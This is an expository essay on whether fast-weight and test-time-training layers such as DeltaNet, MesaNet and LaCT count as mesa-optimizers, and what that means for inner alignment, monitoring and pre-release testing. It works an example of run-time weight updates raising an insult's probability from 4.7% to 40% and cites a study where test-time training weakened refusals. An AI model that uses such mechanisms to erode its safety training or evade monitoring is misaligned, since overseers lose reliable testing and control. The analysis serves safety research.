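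A delta-rule update is one step of gradient descent, which counts as an optimizer under the definition, but the step is a search only in a weak sense because it doesn't compare its result with any alternative. The original mesa-layer calculates the best matrix with an algebraic formula, whereas MesaNet's solver improves a guess until the remaining error is small. Both give the same answer to the same regression problem, so the difference wouldn't affect the rest of the network. The definition still seems to count only the solver as a search, because it depends on the algorithm and not the result. TreeQN, which compares alternative branches, is the clearest case of search in the table.

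The definition also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. A delta-rule program computes the error v − Wk but doesn't need to square it, so its objective, the squared error, may appear only in the designers' derivation. In end-to-end test-time training, however, the program computes the loss and differentiates it.

This requirement was the central issue in a forum dispute about the 2022 paper on learned gradient descent. The LessWrong post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes both sides. The commenter davidad took the results as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought the word "optimizer" was meaningless here unless the system could adapt to a different objective. Otherwise, one can call any program an optimizer by choosing a function that its behavior already maximizes.

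The delta rule partly passes nostalgebraist's test. It adjusts W to fit any value vector it receives, so its target can change from one token to the next. But a programmer would have to rewrite the update to use another kind of loss, such as one that ignores large errors. A general gradient descent program can use any differentiable loss, and a tree search can use any function that predicts rewards. By this standard, layers that derive their updates automatically from a loss are closer to being optimizers than layers with a fixed update formula, even when both compute the same numbers.

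The designs differ most in how far the effects of their inner processes extend. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a system whose outputs are chosen to satisfy its mesa-objective may behave as if it were trying to move the world in a particular direction. TreeQN is the only one of the five designs with an inner process that evaluates actions, so it comes closest to the strict definition if its learned predictions work as intended.

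End-to-end test-time training changes much more of the network than a delta-rule layer does, but its inner loop still treats the tokens as given and selects only weights. It does not choose outputs to lower the model's later loss; doing so would steer a conversation towards predictable text.

### Designed optimizers with learned objectives

Von Oswald and colleagues have used the term "mesa-optimizer" in different ways. In 2022, they concluded that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers. Their 2023 paper on the mesa-layer reserved the term for a mechanism that a model acquires through training rather than by design, and described DeltaNet as "hardwired" to take one gradient step. By this usage, DeltaNet is not a mesa-optimizer, and neither is the mesa-layer, despite its name.

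In *MesaNet*, von Oswald and colleagues connect the layer to mesa-optimization in another way, saying that next-token training discovers the inner objectives but not the optimizers themselves. The 2019 paper is compatible with this view, because Hubinger and colleagues also count a system with a hard-coded search and a learned model of its reward as a mesa-optimizer. A built-in optimizer is therefore not disqualified just because someone designed it.

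But training only adjusts the keys, values, gates and penalty in each head's objective, which is always a weighted squared error. The few heads whose problems get harder as the text grows often forget almost nothing, so apparently some heads fit the whole text while others concentrate on recent tokens. This indicates how much text each head uses, but not what it learns from that text.

Steven Byrnes described a similar combination of a written algorithm and learned objectives in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (2020). In his scenario, programmers write an inner algorithm that learns about the world, plans and acts. An outer part monitors it in real time and steers it towards the desired goals, for example by sending rewards. The programmers know the algorithm, but by default they don't know what goals it has at any given time. Byrnes considered this at least about as likely a route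 to advanced AI as the one in the 2019 paper, and argued that it has its own inner alignment problem.

He also explained why programmers might be unable to write the goal into the code. If the system forms its concepts from data, it has no concept of a paperclip at the start, so the code can't refer to one in a goal such as making paperclips. Sequence layers have a similar limitation. A programmer can write "return v when given k", but not "remember who promised what", because nothing in an untrained network represents a promise.

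The resemblance is otherwise limited. Byrnes counts a system as an optimizer only if it at least sometimes plans ahead, which a regression layer does not do. His inner algorithm also runs for one long episode without a reset and receives steering signals throughout. A sequence layer normally starts afresh with each text, and the slow weights that determine its objective stay fixed during use. Byrnes later called the post old and referred readers to newer work. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his division of the brain into a part that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired part that determines what the first part should learn.

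### A narrow loss with learned targets

One reason not to worry about these layers is that their objectives are narrow. A delta-rule step can lower ‖v − Wk‖² only by changing W. The loss does not depend on how much money, computing power or influence the system has, and the layer does not compare the effects its output might have on people. Even a perfect optimizer of this loss would not seek power, because it would only find the matrix with the smallest error.

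However, training can put almost anything the network represents into the keys and values. Suppose each token's vector encodes who is speaking and how hostile they seem. If the key picks out the speaker and the value picks out the hostility, the memory learns which people seem hostile. The loss is still a squared error between vectors, but what the memory stores now affects how the network treats people. The network's other layers determine whether it uses this information to calm someone down or to manipulate them.

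The arithmetic of a narrow objective can also serve a different purpose. MesaNet's solver computes a vector q* by solving (H + Λ)q* = q. The same vector maximizes

qᵀa − ½aᵀ(H + Λ)a

over all possible vectors a. If a describes how much of each action to take, q gives the benefit of each action, and H + Λ describes their costs, then this is a simple planning problem. For example, suppose the benefits are (2, 2), and H + Λ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The best a is then (1, 2), which uses less of the more expensive action. A network could in principle arrange its keys and queries so that the solver makes this kind of trade-off, even though its designers derived it from a memory task.

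The algebra allows this, but that doesn't show that any trained network does it. Other layers would also have to estimate the benefits and drawbacks and turn the answer into behaviour. The layer's narrow loss is therefore good evidence that the layer has no dangerous goal of its own, but weak evidence about whether the network that uses it has one.

### Replacing a learned optimizer or helping to build one

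Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded optimization might reduce the benefit of learning an optimizer, since the network would already have one. They add that the built-in optimization has to be relevant to the task, and give tree search as an example. A layer that fits values to keys could make learning regression less useful, but it would not obviously replace a learned planner.

Their toy model of mesa-optimization helps to show when such a replacement would happen. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend. It can use f(x) of them to find an algorithm that itself contributes x bits in every situation it meets. The remaining bits go into tuning the network's behaviour directly, but have to be divided among N different situations. Each situation then receives

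(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of optimization. The more varied the environment, the thinner the tuning is spread and the more a learned optimizer is worth.

Suppose training supplies P = 100 bits of optimization across N = 10 situations, and finding an optimizer that contributes x bits in each situation uses f(x) = x² of them. Tuning alone gives each situation 10 bits. If each situation needs 12 bits and more would not help, training has to find an optimizer that contributes about 2.8 bits, because finding it leaves fewer bits for tuning. A built-in optimizer that supplies 2 bits in each situation removes this need. But if more bits always improve performance, the best choice is x = 5 with or without the built-in optimizer, because it adds the same 2 bits for every x.

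A built-in optimizer could also make it easier for the model to learn another. If its parts halved the penalty f(x) from x² to x²/2, the best x would rise from 5 to 10. Language modelling looks more like the case without a ceiling, since any improvement in prediction lowers the training loss. So the argument that built-in optimization removes the pressure to learn more of it is weaker for language modelling than for a task that a simple method can solve completely.

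Two other points in the 2019 paper support the idea that built-in parts could help. Training usually works by small improvements, so it may fail to find an algorithm that becomes useful only once most of its parts are in place. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that optimization algorithms are like this. A layer that already performs a gradient step or solves a regression would provide one of those parts from the start. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a network to learn complicated optimization more easily if it can store intermediate results, because it then need not finish a computation within one output. Fast weights can store such results, but so can attention's keys and values.

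The small experiments with the mesa-layer offer some evidence on both sides. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer outperformed a much deeper transformer, so the built-in solver seems to have replaced several learned layers. But the solver relied on token binding, which the softmax layer still had to learn, and networks made only of mesa-layers generally did worse. So the built-in optimizer replaced one stage of a learned algorithm and became part of a new one. Token binding and the solver both served to predict synthetic sequences, and neither involved planning.

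### What a written objective makes it possible to check

Researchers who suspect that a transformer has learned an optimizer first have to find it. *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a forum post by Blaine, describes how difficult this can be. In a 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues compared how the predictions of a trained network and a gradient-descent model change with the input. The two matched for a single linear attention layer, but not fully for deeper networks or softmax attention. They obtained a match for deeper linear networks by using a variant of gradient descent with an extra adjustable parameter. Blaine objected that such freedom makes it easier to find an algorithm that fits.

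A delta-rule layer's update is explicit in its design, so a developer can record its error at every token, save the memory matrix, and stop or reverse the updates. In MesaNet, a developer can also record how many steps each head's solver needs. Some forum readers welcomed the mesa-layer because they preferred an optimizer that people build and understand to one that emerges by accident. One of them still expected the layers to give little control over what the whole network optimizes for.

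Qwen3.5 has 45 delta-rule layers with 64 memory matrices each, or 2,880 matrices in total. Over a text of 100,000 tokens, a complete log of the inner loss would contain 288 million values. Automatic tools could look for sudden changes in it, but somebody would still have to work out what the changes meant.

The inner loss has no fixed scale. Suppose a linear memory starts at zero, and we halve all its value vectors and double the weights that process its output. The network makes the same predictions, but the inner loss falls to a quarter. A lower loss in one layer than in another therefore does not show that the first has a better memory. A developer would have to compare each layer with its own normal behaviour, or at least measure the error relative to the size of the values.

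A more serious limitation is that the written objective may not describe what the layer contributes. LaCT models trained to raise their inner loss predict about as well as models trained to lower it, so the sign of the update alone is little guide to the network's behaviour. Freezing the memory is more informative, but it shows only whether a network relies on the updates, as TTT-Linear models do, not what it uses them for.

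Access to the built-in optimizer is still useful because it lets researchers test a claim about a known part of the network. With a learned optimizer, they may not know which part to test. But any goal the network has could lie in its ordinary feedforward layers or in the way many layers work together, and a complete record of the inner losses would not reveal such a goal.

### When the inner loss is the training loss

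The inner loss in end-to-end test-time training has the same formula as the base objective, but this doesn't guarantee inner alignment, because the inner loop applies the formula only to the text it receives. If that text is full of mistakes, lowering the loss means getting better at predicting mistakes.

The two objectives can also diverge when developers train a model further to be helpful or to refuse dangerous requests, because that training uses other objectives while the inner loop still uses next-token loss. Suppose a model gives an insult a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−u)) at a certain point in a sentence, and safety training has set u to −3, which makes the probability 4.7%. If the model reads three sentences that contain the insult at that point, and takes one gradient step of size 1 on u after each, the probability rises to 11%, 24% and then 40%. These steps reduce next-token loss,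 as the inner loop is meant to do, but they also undo part of the safety training.

The example shows that an inner loop can use the same loss formula as training without optimizing for what the developers intended. It does not show that weight updates are worse than ordinary context, because a model with fixed weights may also predict more insults after processing several. Even if the inner loop's objective matched the base objective perfectly, that would solve only inner alignment. Predicting human text well includes predicting lies and threats well, and whether developers should want a system to optimize for that is a question of outer alignment.

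Hubinger and colleagues thought hard-coded optimization might help with inner alignment, but in a different arrangement, with a powerful built-in search and a separate model trained directly to predict the base objective. Training would reward that model for accurate predictions, even when an inaccurate prediction happened to produce good behaviour. This would avoid some of the ways a network can acquire the wrong objective. They warned that the learned model could still be wrong in situations unlike those in training, where the data do not determine the correct answer.

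Layers with key-value binding lack this safeguard. Training selects their inner tasks only by how much they help the network predict, which is the kind of indirect selection that worried Hubinger and colleagues. The designers of end-to-end test-time training specify the formula of the inner loss directly, so the formula avoids this problem. But what the weights learn from a new text still depends on their starting values, which training selected for performance on other texts.

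### Testing a model that changes as it reads

Developers usually test a model before they release it, and assume that the released model is the same one. This assumption still holds for a model with fast weights if its memory always starts from the same state and resets after each text. The fast weights change as the model processes a text, so after 50,000 tokens they differ from those it started with, but the complete system has not changed. Apart from any random sampling, the same text produces the same memory and predictions every time.

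Ordinary transformers also behave differently depending on what they have read. In linear attention, a list of keys and values gives the same output as a matrix W, so calling the matrix's entries "weights" is little reason to require extra safety tests. How long a change lasts and how much of the network it can affect matter more for testing.

Test prompts also need to be long enough to trigger weight updates. The end-to-end model first updates its weights after reading 1,000 tokens, and LaCT updates its memory only after a chunk of at least about 2,000. A safety test made of short questions would therefore examine only the starting weights. Testers would need long conversations and documents, including some where the relevant material comes early and the question comes after several updates. Long inputs matter for ordinary transformers too, but a transformer has no mechanism that starts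 only after a certain number of tokens.

It can also be harder to remove something from a fast-weight memory than from attention's list. In the earlier example with two overlapping keys, the delta rule wrote 1 at a = (1, 0), then 0 at b = (0.6, 0.8), which left W = (0.64, −0.48). Suppose a user now asks the system to forget the first pair. Subtracting what the layer wrote at a gives W = (−0.36, −0.48). But if the layer had never read a, its memory would already have returned the correct value at b, and W would be (0, 0). The two results differ because the write at b corrected for what the layer had stored at a. To remove the first pair reliably, the system has to process the text again without it. In an additive memory without decay, subtracting the original write would be enough if the layer's other inputs stayed the same.

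There is some evidence that weight updates can weaken safety training, but it comes from a different kind of system. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that brief updates on the user's prompt alone made ordinary transformers more likely to comply with harmful requests. On average, the share of requests that produced at least one unsafe answer in ten attempts rose from 4% to 17%, but the largest models hardly changed. The weights were restored after each answer, so a reset limits how long the damage lasts but does not protect the answer in progress.

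These transformers had not been trained to work with updates, whereas the outer loop trains a fast-weight model to do so. This might make the fast-weight model's behaviour more stable, but next-token training does not specifically reward preserving refusals. Developers could run safety training with the inner loop switched on, so that the training covers the weights the model will have after reading. Antonelli and colleagues call for alignment methods that account for run-time updates. As a first defence, they suggest that providers compare a model's predictions on a private set of harmful text before and after an update, though they doubt that this would stop attackers who adapt to the check.

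Optimization during use can also make a model safer. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the vectors representing the prompt, but not the model's weights, so that a moderation system rates the answer as less harmful. Neither of these studies concerns fast-weight layers, so they can't show how much such layers would weaken or improve safety training.

A fast-weight memory is separate from the slow weights, which could help with monitoring. When a model gives a worrying answer, its developer can restore the memory from an earlier point, or reset it to its starting state, and see whether the answer changes. In a model with sliding-window attention, the recent text stays available during this test, so a different answer would point to the memory as the cause. But a network that depends heavily on its memory may produce nonsense without it, and a different answer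 would then show only that the network was no longer working properly.

Updates that persist from one text to the next are a bigger change. After enough of them, the results of tests done before release no longer apply to the model, and two initially identical copies may behave differently because they have read different texts. If several users share one copy, what one user writes could affect the responses the others receive. Developers would have to keep old versions of the weights, repeat their tests regularly, and decide which texts the model may learn from.

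In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that storing information across episodes would make complex learned optimization easier, but they described a network that could store information this way as completely hypothetical. Dynamic evaluation had already carried weight changes through a whole test set, but only to improve predictions of text that was fixed in advance, so the model's outputs could not affect its later training data. A deployed system with lasting updates would also learn from conversations that its own answers had influenced.
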